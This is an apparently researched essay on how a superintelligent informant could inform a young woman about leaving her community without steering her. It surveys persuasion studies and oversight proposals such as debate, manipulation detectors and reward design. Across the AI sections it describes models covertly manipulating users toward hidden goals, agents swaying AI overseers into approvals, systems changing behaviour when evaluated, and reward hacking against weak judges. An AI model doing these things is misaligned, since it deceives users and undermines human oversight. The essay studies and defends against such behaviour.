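Economists usually assume that workers know roughly what other employers would pay them. Jäger, Roth and colleagues tested this in Germany in *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*. They asked employees how their pay would change if they had to leave their job and find another in the same occupation within three months. They could link the survey answers of 558 people to official wage records. They estimated the correct answers mainly from how pay had changed for coworkers who left the same firm and spent some time unemployed.

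Workers whose pay would have changed by 10 per cent if they had moved to another employer expected it to change by about 1 per cent. They seemed to assume that other employers paid much as their own did. This mistake matters most to people in low-paying firms. Workers at firms about a quarter of the way up the pay ranking underestimated what they could earn elsewhere by about 10 percentage points. Mara could make the same mistake even if no one had lied to her. If she has known only a strict community, she may assume that the others are nearly as strict.

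Jäger and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 2,468 full-time employees. Everyone saw a chart of their own pay next to their guess at the average pay of similar workers, and a randomly chosen half also saw the true average. Those who saw it corrected roughly half of the error in their guess. Those among them who had guessed 10 points too low also raised their estimate of what they themselves could earn elsewhere by almost 5 points, while those who had guessed too high lowered theirs.

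For every 10 points that people raised that estimate, their stated chance of quitting rose by 2.6 percentage points, from an average of about 23 per cent, and their stated chance of asking for a raise rose by 4 points. So information about other places can also help people who stay. Mara might use what she learns about the farming commune to ask her elders for more freedom at home.

The experiment asked people at the end of the same survey what they would do, but did not measure whether anyone quit. The kind of fact also mattered. In an earlier version, the researchers told workers only the national median wage for their occupation, which barely changed what they thought they could earn elsewhere. If Mara is similar, she would learn less from an average for all newcomers to the commune than from how people from communities like hers have fared there.

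Better evidence on actual moves comes from the Seattle area, where Peter Bergman, Raj Chetty and colleagues ran an experiment with low-income families with rent vouchers. Some families received information about neighbourhoods where poor children tend to do well later in life, along with money and personal help finding a flat and dealing with landlords. This raised the share who moved to such neighbourhoods from 15 to 53 per cent. In a second phase, information and money without the personal help had a much smaller effect.

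These families had already been free to live in the better neighbourhoods, so the result supports Galston's view that a meaningful right to leave requires more than knowledge. But the programme had decided which neighbourhoods were good, and its staff helped people move to those. If an enforcer helped Mara move to some communities but only described others, its help could influence her more than anything it said.

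### Watching the West from East Germany

In the 1980s most East Germans could receive West German television, but hills and distance cut off much of the district around Dresden. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) treats this as a natural experiment, since geography largely determined who could watch. It uses a formerly secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter before the Berlin Wall fell. In the Dresden district, 64 per cent of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2 per cent in the seven other districts.

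Kern and Hainmueller found that watching made people more supportive of the regime. It raised their agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany" by about 0.2 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. This estimate uses only the differences in viewing that geography caused. A direct comparison showed about equal support among viewers and non-viewers, but it could mislead because people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch.

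Applications to emigrate followed the same pattern. In 1988 there were 16.4 new applications for every 1,000 residents of the Dresden district, compared with an average of about 7.5 across the eight districts. Within the Dresden district, counties with no reception had about 6 applications per 1,000 residents between 1985 and 1988, while counties with any reception had fewer than 3. People could lose their jobs for applying, so these figures are harder to dismiss than survey answers.

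West German news reported on unemployment, crime and drug abuse, which might have put viewers off the West. The survey only weakly supports this explanation, because viewers felt slightly less attached to West Germany but the difference could have been due to chance. Watching West German television more clearly raised people's satisfaction with their leisure, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Kern and Hainmueller conclude that East Germans watched mainly for entertainment, and that it made life under the regime easier to bear. Officials in one town, who were pleading to keep a satellite dish that residents had put up illegally, reported that everyone who had applied to emigrate had withdrawn the application. They may have exaggerated to save the dish.

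Western television did change some views as one might expect. Hartmann used the same differences in reception and found that access made East Germans more concerned about pollution and less hostile to foreigners. PoliSciData's *Less Censorship Didn't Mean More Stability* summarises research finding that, during the mass emigration of 1989, viewers disapproved of censorship on state television if Western news let them detect it. Specific reports could therefore damage the regime's credibility even if television as a whole made people more content. In a later article, which The Monkey Cage (2011) describes, Kern argued that Western broadcasts did not help to spread the protests of 1989.

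People around Dresden may have been unhappy partly because they couldn't watch programmes that the rest of the country enjoyed. If so, television would have removed a grievance, and what it taught viewers about the West would have mattered little. Unlike Mara, the East Germans also could not act freely on what they learned. Still, their experience suggests that the number of people who leave is a poor measure of an informant. An enforcer that wanted few people to leave Mara's village could supply it with excellent films from the outside world.

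### Counsellors who try not to advise

Genetic counsellors help people understand inherited risks and decide, for example, whether to have a test during pregnancy. Their profession has long held that they should not direct these decisions. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* explains that this principle was partly a way of breaking with eugenics, and that Switzerland has written it into law. Non-directiveness, like neutrality, has no agreed definition.

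Michie, Bron and colleagues (1997), in *Nondirectiveness in genetic counseling*, examined how well counsellors avoided directing their clients. In transcripts of 131 consultations, they found an average of 5.8 pieces of advice per consultation, 5.8 statements that expressed a view about what the client did, thought or felt, and 1.7 that selectively encouraged it. None of the 11 counsellors described their own style as "not at all" directive. Half of the clients who faced a decision felt that the counsellor had steered them.

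Some of these statements were probably harmless. A counsellor might, for example, advise a client to bring her sister to the next appointment. But the three measures of directiveness did not agree, which is more troubling. Counsellors who considered themselves directive were no more likely than others to seem so to their clients or to the people rating the transcripts. If the same were true of Mara's informant, asking it, asking her and reading the transcript could give three different answers about whether it had steered her.

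None of the measures was related to clients' satisfaction or anxiety, so asking clients how satisfied they were would not have helped either. Counsellors gave more advice to clients of lower social status and to those who seemed very worried. Mara has no money of her own and faces a frightening decision, so she would fit both descriptions. Counsellors who had received counselling training made more evaluative statements than those who had not.

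Eleven counsellors in the 1990s are a small sample, but *Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations*, a more recent article on genetic counselling, describes a similar difficulty. Midwives and obstetricians report slipping into directive advice, partly because patients ask for it. Mara would very likely ask the superintelligence what it would do in her place. A refusal might seem evasive to her, and an answer from something that knows her so well would be hard to set aside.

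### Aids that start with the patient's values

Hospitals also use written, video and online decision aids, which set out a patient's options, describe the benefits and harms of each, and help her work out which of these matter most to her. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 209 trials with 107,698 participants for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. The trials covered 71 decisions, many of them about heart treatments and cancer screening.

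Patients who used decision aids scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point scale of knowledge and were almost twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. Jenkins reports in *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review* that they also felt better informed and more often chose options that fitted their values, and that their consultations were not much longer. This is the best evidence that an informant can improve people's choices without favouring any option. A decision aid is also easier to check than a conversation, because critics can read exactly what every patient saw.

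The comparison sometimes favored decision aids, because patients who did not get one may have received general information or nothing at all, according to Cochrane's *Decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions*. Jordan (2024), in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare*, reports that there was inadequate evidence on whether patients later kept to their choices, and that no trial measured health outcomes linked to their preferences.

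That gap matters more for Mara than for most patients, because the commune might change what she values. An aid could help her make a choice that perfectly fits her current values and still leave her with little idea whether she will be glad of it.

### A model with a hidden goal

Researchers have tested AI systems that are trying to change people's minds much more often than ones that are trying not to. In one of the largest such studies, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India consider a question about public policy, investment or health. Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three sources:

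- A model with instructions to use particular manipulative techniques in pursuit of a hidden goal.
- The same model with only the hidden goal, and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
- A set of cards with fixed arguments, which participants turned over and read.

The model was Gemini 3 Pro, and each conversation had at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants rated their view again and could act on it, for instance by giving part of their bonus to a campaign group they believed was real.

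The first three rows of the table show the share of people who changed sides, among those who at first opposed what the cards or the model favoured. The other rows show the share of all participants who committed some of their bonus money.

| | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides: public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides: investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
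| Changed sides: health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money: public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money: investment | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Talking to the model changed far more minds about investments than reading the cards did, and somewhat more about policy. On health, the model changed significantly more minds than the cards only when it was given manipulative instructions. The effects on behaviour were smaller, and among those involving money, only the effects in the investment task were statistically significant.

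Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details of investing. In the health task, participants found the model repetitive and not very knowledgeable, and the cards may have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews by people who had tried the products. Results in India also usually differed from those in the other two countries. A model's success in one setting was therefore a poor guide to its success in another. Nobody has tested a model on people who grew up in a closed religious community.

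The model changed about as many minds on policy when the researchers gave it only the hidden goal as when they asked for manipulation, though it used manipulative techniques less often. Another AI system checked its replies in the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 9 per cent of replies when the model had only the hidden goal, and in 30 per cent when the researchers had asked for manipulation.

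Part of the explanation may be that some cues backfire. The model was less likely to persuade people in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to persuade them where it disparaged some group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting. But an informant that has to correct what Mara's elders told her could easily end up casting doubt on the elders in general.

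Both versions also argued for one side, and ordinary one-sided argument may explain most of the effect. None of the eight cues covers omission, so an informant that told Mara only the five favourable facts about the commune could get a perfect score on this test. Participants were not much better at noticing one-sidedness. Those who discussed policy with the hidden-goal model rated it 3.7 out of 5 on average for being balanced and objective.

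The cards were one-sided too, so the study compares three forms of advocacy. It doesn't measure how far any of them moved people from the views they would have reached after a fair account.

### Help from an assistant with something to sell

A smaller experiment did include an assistant that tried to benefit the user. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas about purchases or about emotional problems such as conflicts with others. Each dilemma had four options, and the researchers considered one best and the other three harmful. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three AI assistants and rated them again. The other two assistants had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option, and one of them also had a list of psychological tactics.

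In the emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 42 per cent of cases after talking to the assistant with the hidden incentive, compared with 13 per cent after talking to the helpful one. For purchases, the rates were about 60 per cent with the hidden incentive and 28 or 36 per cent with the helpful assistant (the figures in the paper's results and summary differ). Adding psychological tactics barely changed these rates, and manipulative instructions likewise made little difference in most of the Google DeepMind comparisons.

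Most participants thought the assistants with hidden incentives were helpful. In the purchasing dilemmas, 87 per cent called the one without special tactics helpful, and only 13 per cent mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive.

Even with the helpful assistant, a fair number of people ended up with a worse option than they started with. Some might have changed their minds anyway, and the study had no group without an assistant for comparison. The helpful assistant was also neutral only in that it had no hidden motive. It still tried to guide people to the best option, which is reasonable when the alternatives include a product that doesn't exist. But nobody can determine the best community for Mara in the same way.

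Jillian Fisher and colleagues also used a politically unbiased model as a baseline, comparing it with models that leaned left or right. They found that people's opinions and decisions moved towards the bias of the model they had talked to, even when it conflicted with their own party loyalties. Neither study was designed to test whether two equally neutral systems would lead the same people to different choices, which is what Mara would need to know.

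### When the persuasion is open

The largest experiments have been about politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Tailoring arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive, and using a larger model mattered less than how developers trained and instructed it. The most persuasive models filled their replies with facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

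One possible reason is that a model pushed to produce more facts soon runs out of accurate ones. A superintelligence would have far more true facts to choose from, and might be able to fill every reply with them without error. Checking its accuracy would then not reveal that it was trying to persuade. After hearing 20 true things about a commune, Mara might also wrongly assume that the account was complete.

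AI systems already persuade better than people who do it for a living. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI beat debate champions at changing minds. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, so its advantage extended beyond survey answers to what people did.

Covert persuasion can be weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Yamil Velez, Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla studied 3,160 people. A chatbot secretly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved their opinions by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

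This is reassuring about one common fear, that an AI system could change what people think by dropping hints into conversations about other things, but less so about an AI that people consult for information. Sabour and colleagues found large effects from an assistant's hidden motives, probably in part because participants had asked for help with the same choice it was trying to influence. They were also choosing among products they had never heard of, while people usually already have some opinion about an economic policy. Mara will be in much the same position as those participants when she asks about the commune.

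The 21 points also show the limits of requiring an informant to be open about its aims. Telling people that a chatbot is trying to change their minds evidently doesn't stop it from succeeding. That may be legitimate if its arguments are good. But a rule that banned only secrecy would leave an enforcer free to use the method that worked far better in this experiment.

### From opinions to a place to live

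People choosing a home should be harder to sway than people doing these tasks. Mara can take months to decide, talk to her mother and visit the commune, whereas many of the participants had a few minutes and little to lose. Leaving a family is also a very personal decision, and in Sabour and colleagues' study, people kept an initially good choice more often in the emotional dilemmas than in the purchases, perhaps because they trusted their own judgement more about personal matters.

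However, participants in these studies usually had many other sources of information. If the AI told them something false about a tax, they might hear the opposite on the news that evening. Mara may have only the informant and her elders to ask, and the informant could be there every evening for years. We can learn little about her situation from an experiment with one conversation, and not much more from one that gave people unrequested arguments about economics for eight weeks.

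It is also unclear how much more persuasive a superintelligence would be. Larger models were only modestly more persuasive in 2025, perhaps because there are only so many good reasons to change one's mind and people can ignore the rest. Tailoring arguments to the listener had a small effect, which might mean that most people respond to much the same arguments. But those models had limited information about the strangers they were talking to. A system that had talked with Mara since she was a child might be able to identify the one fact that would decide the matter for her, and no experiment has come close to testing that.

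An informant's effect could matter even if it were much smaller than 21 points. If Mara is almost evenly torn between home and the commune, an effect too small for most of these experiments to detect could decide where she lives. Opinions can drift back after a conversation, but a move brings new friends, new habits and perhaps a break with her parents. By the time the informant's influence wore off, she might have good reasons to stay.

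There is much less evidence about informants who sincerely try to be neutral. Some of the most telling comes from the genetic counsellors, who had a professional duty not to direct anyone but whose clients often felt directed anyway. A superintelligence might control what it says better than a tired counsellor does. Unlike the counsellors, it would also know in advance what effect each remark would have.

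## How could a superintelligence inform people without persuading them?

The builders of an AI informant can choose what to reward it for, whereas nobody can choose what a genetic counsellor hopes her clients will do. Developers train many AI systems by scoring their behaviour and strengthening whatever raises the score, called the reward. An informant whose reward rose whenever members stayed in the community would tend to learn how to keep them there. Its builders should therefore make sure that its reward doesn't depend on what Mara decides, and give people who are much less capable than the informant some way to check this.

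Instructions can also create a motive. *CogManip* (2026) tested two AI models that had been told to prioritise a particular outcome, such as steering the user towards one option or making the user more dependent. DeepSeek-V3.2 turned to emotional tactics that weaken a person's resistance, while GPT-5.4's behaviour hardly changed. Some models may ignore such instructions, but it is safer not to give them.

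### Cutting the path from choice to reward

The informant's message changes what Mara understands, and what she understands changes what she chooses. The trouble starts if her choice then affects the informant's reward:

message → understanding → choice → reward

The builders want to reward the informant for her understanding alone:

message → understanding → reward

Her understanding still affects where she lives, but the informant no longer profits from the result.

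In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) worked out how to do this for AI systems in general. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. People's political beliefs are one of their examples, and Mara's choice of home would be another. In their analysis, a system has a reason to control something only if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. They block the path by calculating the reward with the delicate thing set to how it would have turned out after some default action, whatever the system actually did.

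The paper's simplest example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns it 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a man is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes him into a river to get past. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the man were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, it takes the short path. An informant built this way would have no reason to make Mara decide to leave, but could arrange her journey once she had decided.

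The informant's reward can still depend on Mara's choice in less obvious ways. Suppose the builders reward it according to how well she scores on a test about both communities a year after she decides. If she moved to the commune, she knows both places from experience and scores 90 out of 100, but if she stayed at home she scores 60. An informant that raised her chance of leaving from 10 to 20 per cent would gain 3 points on average (0.1 × 30) without teaching her anything. To prevent this, the builders could test her before she decides, or credit the informant with the score she would have had on average if her chance of leaving had stayed at 10 per cent.

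Developers might also restore the path by accident. If they tested ten versions of the informant and kept the one that led to the fewest disputes, they would be selecting it for its effect on people's choices.

### What remains when the motive is gone

An informant with no motive to steer people can still change where they live. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method, the path-specific objective, makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling. They also simulated a service that recommends articles to people who, by assumption, grow to like whatever they see. Their method slowed the drift in people's tastes but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.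 If Mara is torn between two homes, her choice is not stable, and an informant could change it without aiming to.

Rewarding the informant for her satisfaction would be worse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change the preferences of the people they serve. In one example, Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist, but if he became one, he would want more conspiracy theories. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment loses 100 points the first time it shows him conspiracy theories and gains 100 each time afterwards, so converting him soon produces a net gain. A system that counts only his initial preferences avoids this, but if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one.

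Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives. Each either encouraged influence that people might not want or was so cautious that the system often did nothing. One cautious objective allows the system to act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would judge the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. If Mara and the woman she would become at the commune disagree about what matters, this rule might leave the informant unable to tell her anything.

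They also point out that we can't call something influence without a baseline to compare it with. Their baseline is a system that does nothing. For Mara, that would mean hearing only from her elders, which is hardly neutral. The path-specific method has the same difficulty, because someone has to choose the default action.

Later proposals limit a system's effects as well as its motive. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would cap how much a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in one step. This cap could prevent an informant from converting Mara in a weekend. It should apply only to her values, because one true fact may rightly change her beliefs in a minute. Somebody again has to choose the baseline against which the shift is measured.

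In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) try to make a model's reports respond to evidence but not to pressure, phrasing or prestige. An informant with this property would tell Mara the same thing however confidently an elder contradicted it, but would change its answer if he produced new figures. This would keep its answers honest, but the informant would still have to choose which facts to mention.

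*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor on a fixed body of data to estimate how likely statements are to be true, without ever rewarding or selecting it for what happens after people hear its answers. It could then forecast Mara's reaction to a message without having been trained to bring about any particular reaction. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training target equally well, and the factor by which training might increase that share. If the share were one in a million and the factor 100, the probability would be at most 1 in 10,000. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that both numbers are small.

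This proof concerns harms that would take many coordinated errors, whereas an informant can steer Mara without making any errors. The predictor only answers questions. A separate program decides what to ask it and which answers to release, so that program could steer her. It would also have to deal with forecasts that come true because someone states them, which might include "you will regret staying" and "you will be happy at home." Bengio and colleagues would have the program choose between such forecasts by explicit rules that people can audit. That is better than a hidden choice, but whoever writes the rules is still choosing for Mara.

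Someone must also decide what counts as understanding. An exam on the commune's housing and finances would leave out what Mara's elders care about most, while a question about what happens to the souls of people who leave would have only disputed answers. Bengio and colleagues' system would help with such claims, because it records that a particular person made a claim and treats its truth as a separate question. Mara could then pass by stating each side's view in terms that side accepts. Stolzenberg might object that a girl who learns a doctrine as "what the elders say" already holds it differently, so even this exam could change her faith.

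The informant might also drill her in the answers. Examiners could prevent this by asking questions it has not seen, such as what would happen if she fell ill during her first winter away.

### Rules that people can read

Outsiders will find it hard to inspect a superintelligence's training, but they can more easily check whether it follows a simple rule. The right rules would limit its power to steer people even if its training had failed.

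The informant could answer only what Mara asks. This would let her choose the topics and spare her unwanted lectures. But if she is certain that people who leave can never see their parents again, she won't ask whether the rule has changed. The informant's answers can also steer her questions. If it mentions that members choose their own work "apart from the winter rota", she will ask about the rota. A system that predicts her well could steer a whole conversation this way, so the informant should first give her a short statement of the material facts.

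The informant could write that statement before knowing who would read it. If it finished the text in January, it couldn't tailor it to an evening in June when Mara's best friend has just moved away. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that when an AI agent argued for a particular outcome, adapting its case to the individual could change people's decisions without changing how they rated the agent. Mara might therefore not notice if a statement had been tailored to sway her. But a general text omits facts that matter mainly to her, such as whether the commune's doctor can treat her asthma, so she would have to ask about those. And if only 40 people in her community come of age each year, a superintelligence that writes for all of them already knows a lot about its readers.

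Using the same questions to describe every community would stop the informant from stressing the food in one place and the rules in another. A single author would still write questions that favoured some communities, so the communities could write them instead. Each would propose one question for every community to answer, including itself, and a public lottery would choose 20 for the year. Mara's elders might ask how many members still pray after ten years, and the commune might ask whether women can own property.

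### Drawing lots among good messages

Even with all these rules, the informant could write many acceptable texts, so it could let a lottery pick one for each member. Outsiders would first check several versions for accuracy, and sample readers would take a comprehension test on each. Only the versions that passed both checks would enter the lottery.

Suppose four orderings of the same facts pass, and 10, 12, 14 and 20 per cent of readers would leave after reading them. An informant that wanted to steer could pick either end of the range, and so decide whether 100 or 200 people in every 1,000 left. A lottery would give an average of

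(10 + 12 + 14 + 20) / 4 = 14 per cent

Nothing makes 14 per cent the correct figure, and a fifth ordering would probably change it. The lottery is meant to be neutral, but its effect isn't, since it might still determine where Mara lives without anyone having chosen that result for her.

An informant that writes all the versions can influence the average. If it replaced the first ordering with another that leads 20 per cent to leave, the average would rise to 16.5 per cent, even though every version had passed the tests. Other parties should therefore write some of the versions, or a mechanical rule should produce them. For example, the pool could contain all 40,320 orders of the same eight paragraphs, provided each paragraph made sense in any position.

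Members also need to know that the draw is fair. To prevent any one party from rigging it, the elders, the commune and a court could each seal a number, then open all three together and use the sum to pick the version.

### Counting who leaves

A lottery also lets outsiders check for steering. Because similar people get different versions by chance, outsiders can compare how many leave after each one. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can now detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. This kind of audit is harder to evade that way, because it uses the informant's ordinary work rather than a separate test.

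The difficulty is that small effects take a great many people to detect. Suppose 10 per cent of members leave after one version, and auditors want to know whether another raises this to 12 per cent. By the usual conventions, they accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. They then need about this many people in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800

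The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to those two conventions. With 40 people coming of age each year, auditors in Mara's community would need about 190 years to fill both groups. Detecting a difference between 10 and 20 per cent would take only about 200 people in each group, or ten years, so a small community could detect only crude steering. Auditors who combined the results from hundreds of communities would detect an informant that generally encouraged people to leave, but might miss one that steered people out of a single troublesome church.

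A clear difference in departures would still not show which version was neutral. If more people leave after reading the second version, it may be persuading them to leave, or the first may be persuading people to stay. Adding a group that receives no text wouldn't resolve this, because its members would know only what their elders had told them. The auditors would learn more by also testing what people understood. If readers of both versions understood equally well, the difference in departures came from the presentation, and the auditors should check that the presentation was chosen only by the lottery.

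### Two AIs and a human judge

Mara can't use departure figures to check whether a particular statement is true. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to check claims by a more capable system. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on claims about ten scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. The share of judges who chose the right answer rose from 41 to 58 per cent after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When a single AI argued for one answer, right or wrong, the share went from 51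 to 49 per cent. Mara would be in much the same position as the judges who had a single AI if her only adviser were an enforcer that might be misleading her.

Combining several human judges' verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent, but having the judges discuss the debate added nothing. When weaker AI models replaced the human judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72 to 48 per cent.

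Human judges also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The trick moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so an average trick may have a smaller effect. But a superintelligence could also select its arguments, and do so more skilfully than the researchers did.

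Training can make debate more reliable. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, rewarded a model for maths solutions that a weaker AI judge accepted. When they trained it without an opponent, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. This worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

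Long arguments are also a problem because a debater can divide a claim into many parts, only one of which is false, and neither side may be able to find the false part. The uncheckable argument for leaving home could be like this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that the opponent estimate how likely each part is to be true, which doesn't require finding the false one. The paper supports this idea with a mathematical proof, not with experiments on people like Mara.

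It is uncertain how well any of this would work with a superintelligence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of oversight methods by Engels and colleagues. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds that most of the favourable results come from experiments that hid the source material from the judge, which made the debaters more useful than they might otherwise be. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

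A debate about Mara's leaflet might best focus on what it leaves out. The opponent would win by producing a true fact that would change a sensible reader's conclusion. An informant that had given her only the five favourable facts about the commune would lose at once. Debate would be much less useful for comparing two complete leaflets that differ only in the order of their facts. It would also fail if both debaters wanted the same result, which is more likely if they are copies of one system.

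### Tools that warn of manipulation

Mara could also use a tool that watches the conversation and warns her about manipulation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built one and tested it on 488 people who asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. The tool highlighted suspicious words, named the tactic and explained what the AI might be trying to achieve. People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim on a 100-point scale without the tool, and 3.3 points with it.

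That is a large reduction, but the tool had an advantage that Mara's would lack. The manipulative AI planned its tactic before each reply, and the tool based its warnings on that plan. An enforcer that wanted to manipulate Mara would not share its plans. When the researchers had another AI detect tactics from the conversation alone, its labels agreed with those of two human readers little more often than chance would predict, though the two readers agreed only moderately with each other.

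Other detectors have similar problems. Akbulut and colleagues used an AI judge to count manipulative cues, but it matched experts' labels only 57 per cent of the time. The detector in *When Agents Persuade* (2026) was good at finding loaded language but unreliable at recognising attempts to sow doubt. A superintelligence could easily avoid loaded language, and these detectors were not built to notice when a true fact is timed to persuade.

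Labels that only identify the speaker do very little to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read messages about public policies, and an AI label had no significant effect on how far the messages persuaded them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found no benefit from an AI label, although nearly everyone remembered seeing it. In the same study, telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce its influence. Mara therefore needs to know what her informant is trying to achieve. But she can't rely on its own statement, because a dishonest informant would also say it had no plans for her.

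### Using personal advisers as checkers

A personal adviser could compare the enforcer's descriptions with other sources and tell Mara about any gaps. The adviser's makers would have to do more than tell it to be loyal, since *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) found that AI agents can fail to serve their users' interests even when instructed to.

The enforcer might also influence the adviser. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, found that every model they tested could get AI overseers to approve requests they would otherwise have rejected. Agents also influenced their equals when negotiating meeting times or doing research together. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), agents accepted steering text uncritically in about half of the records examined and detected manipulation in only about 2 per cent. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) warns that persuasion may change where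 an agent searches and which sources it collects while its final answer still looks plausible. Mara's adviser should therefore keep a record of its searches for someone else to inspect.

More capable agents are harder to fool. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested agents that shop for people and found that the leading models resisted manipulation by sellers, while some smaller ones gave in to appeals to authority or popularity. This is encouraging if a person's AI adviser has to deal with a human recruiter from the commune, but a superintelligence would be far more capable than the adviser and might manipulate it as the sellers did the smaller models.

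Consulting several advisers helps only if they make different mistakes. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) reports that AI shopping agents strongly favour the first offer they receive, and that AI agents' biases are more uniform than people's. Five advisers with this bias could all recommend the community at the top of the enforcer's list, and Mara would take their agreement as confirmation. Each adviser should therefore receive the list in a different random order. The advisers could also have less contact with the enforcer, for example by reading only its published texts and asking questions that it must answer with "yes", "no" or "unknown", since one-word answers leave little room for persuasion.

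### Time to think and a way back

Mara can protect herself from a well-timed message by waiting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis. He believed the American government would have taken a very different and much riskier course if it had been given only 24 hours to decide. Mara's adviser can't make her think faster, but a cooling-off period would give her more time to think.

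However, making her wait before she leaves could trap her in danger, and Nozick rejected compulsory waiting periods as paternalistic. The enforcer could let her go at once and delay only the steps that are hard to reverse. For her first year at the commune, she would keep her property and her place at home, and no promise to stay would bind her. Similarly, European shoppers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days.

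The enforcer can guarantee to pay Mara's fare back and keep a room for her, but it can't make her mother welcome her. If it forced the elders to take back everyone who left, it would override their freedom to decide whom they live with, and the members might shun Mara anyway. As a fair compromise, each community could state in advance the terms on which people may come back, and the enforcer could hold the community to those terms. Mara would then know before leaving how much of her decision she could undo.

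Auditors could compare versions of the leaflet by how many people leave after reading each one and later return. Suppose 100 people left after reading one version and 10 came back, while 200 left after reading another and 60 came back. The second version probably led more people to join a community that didn't suit them. But a low rate of return doesn't show that a version was fair, because the new community may have changed people's values, or they may have had nothing to come back to.

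### What still depends on the enforcer's honesty

Each of these safeguards gives outsiders something that they can establish for themselves, but none works entirely without trust.

| Safeguard | What outsiders can establish | Where they may rely on the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding understanding | How they trained the first version | Later versions, if the enforcer trains its own successors |
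| Lottery | The result of the draw and the published texts | Whether it wrote any of the texts for their effects |
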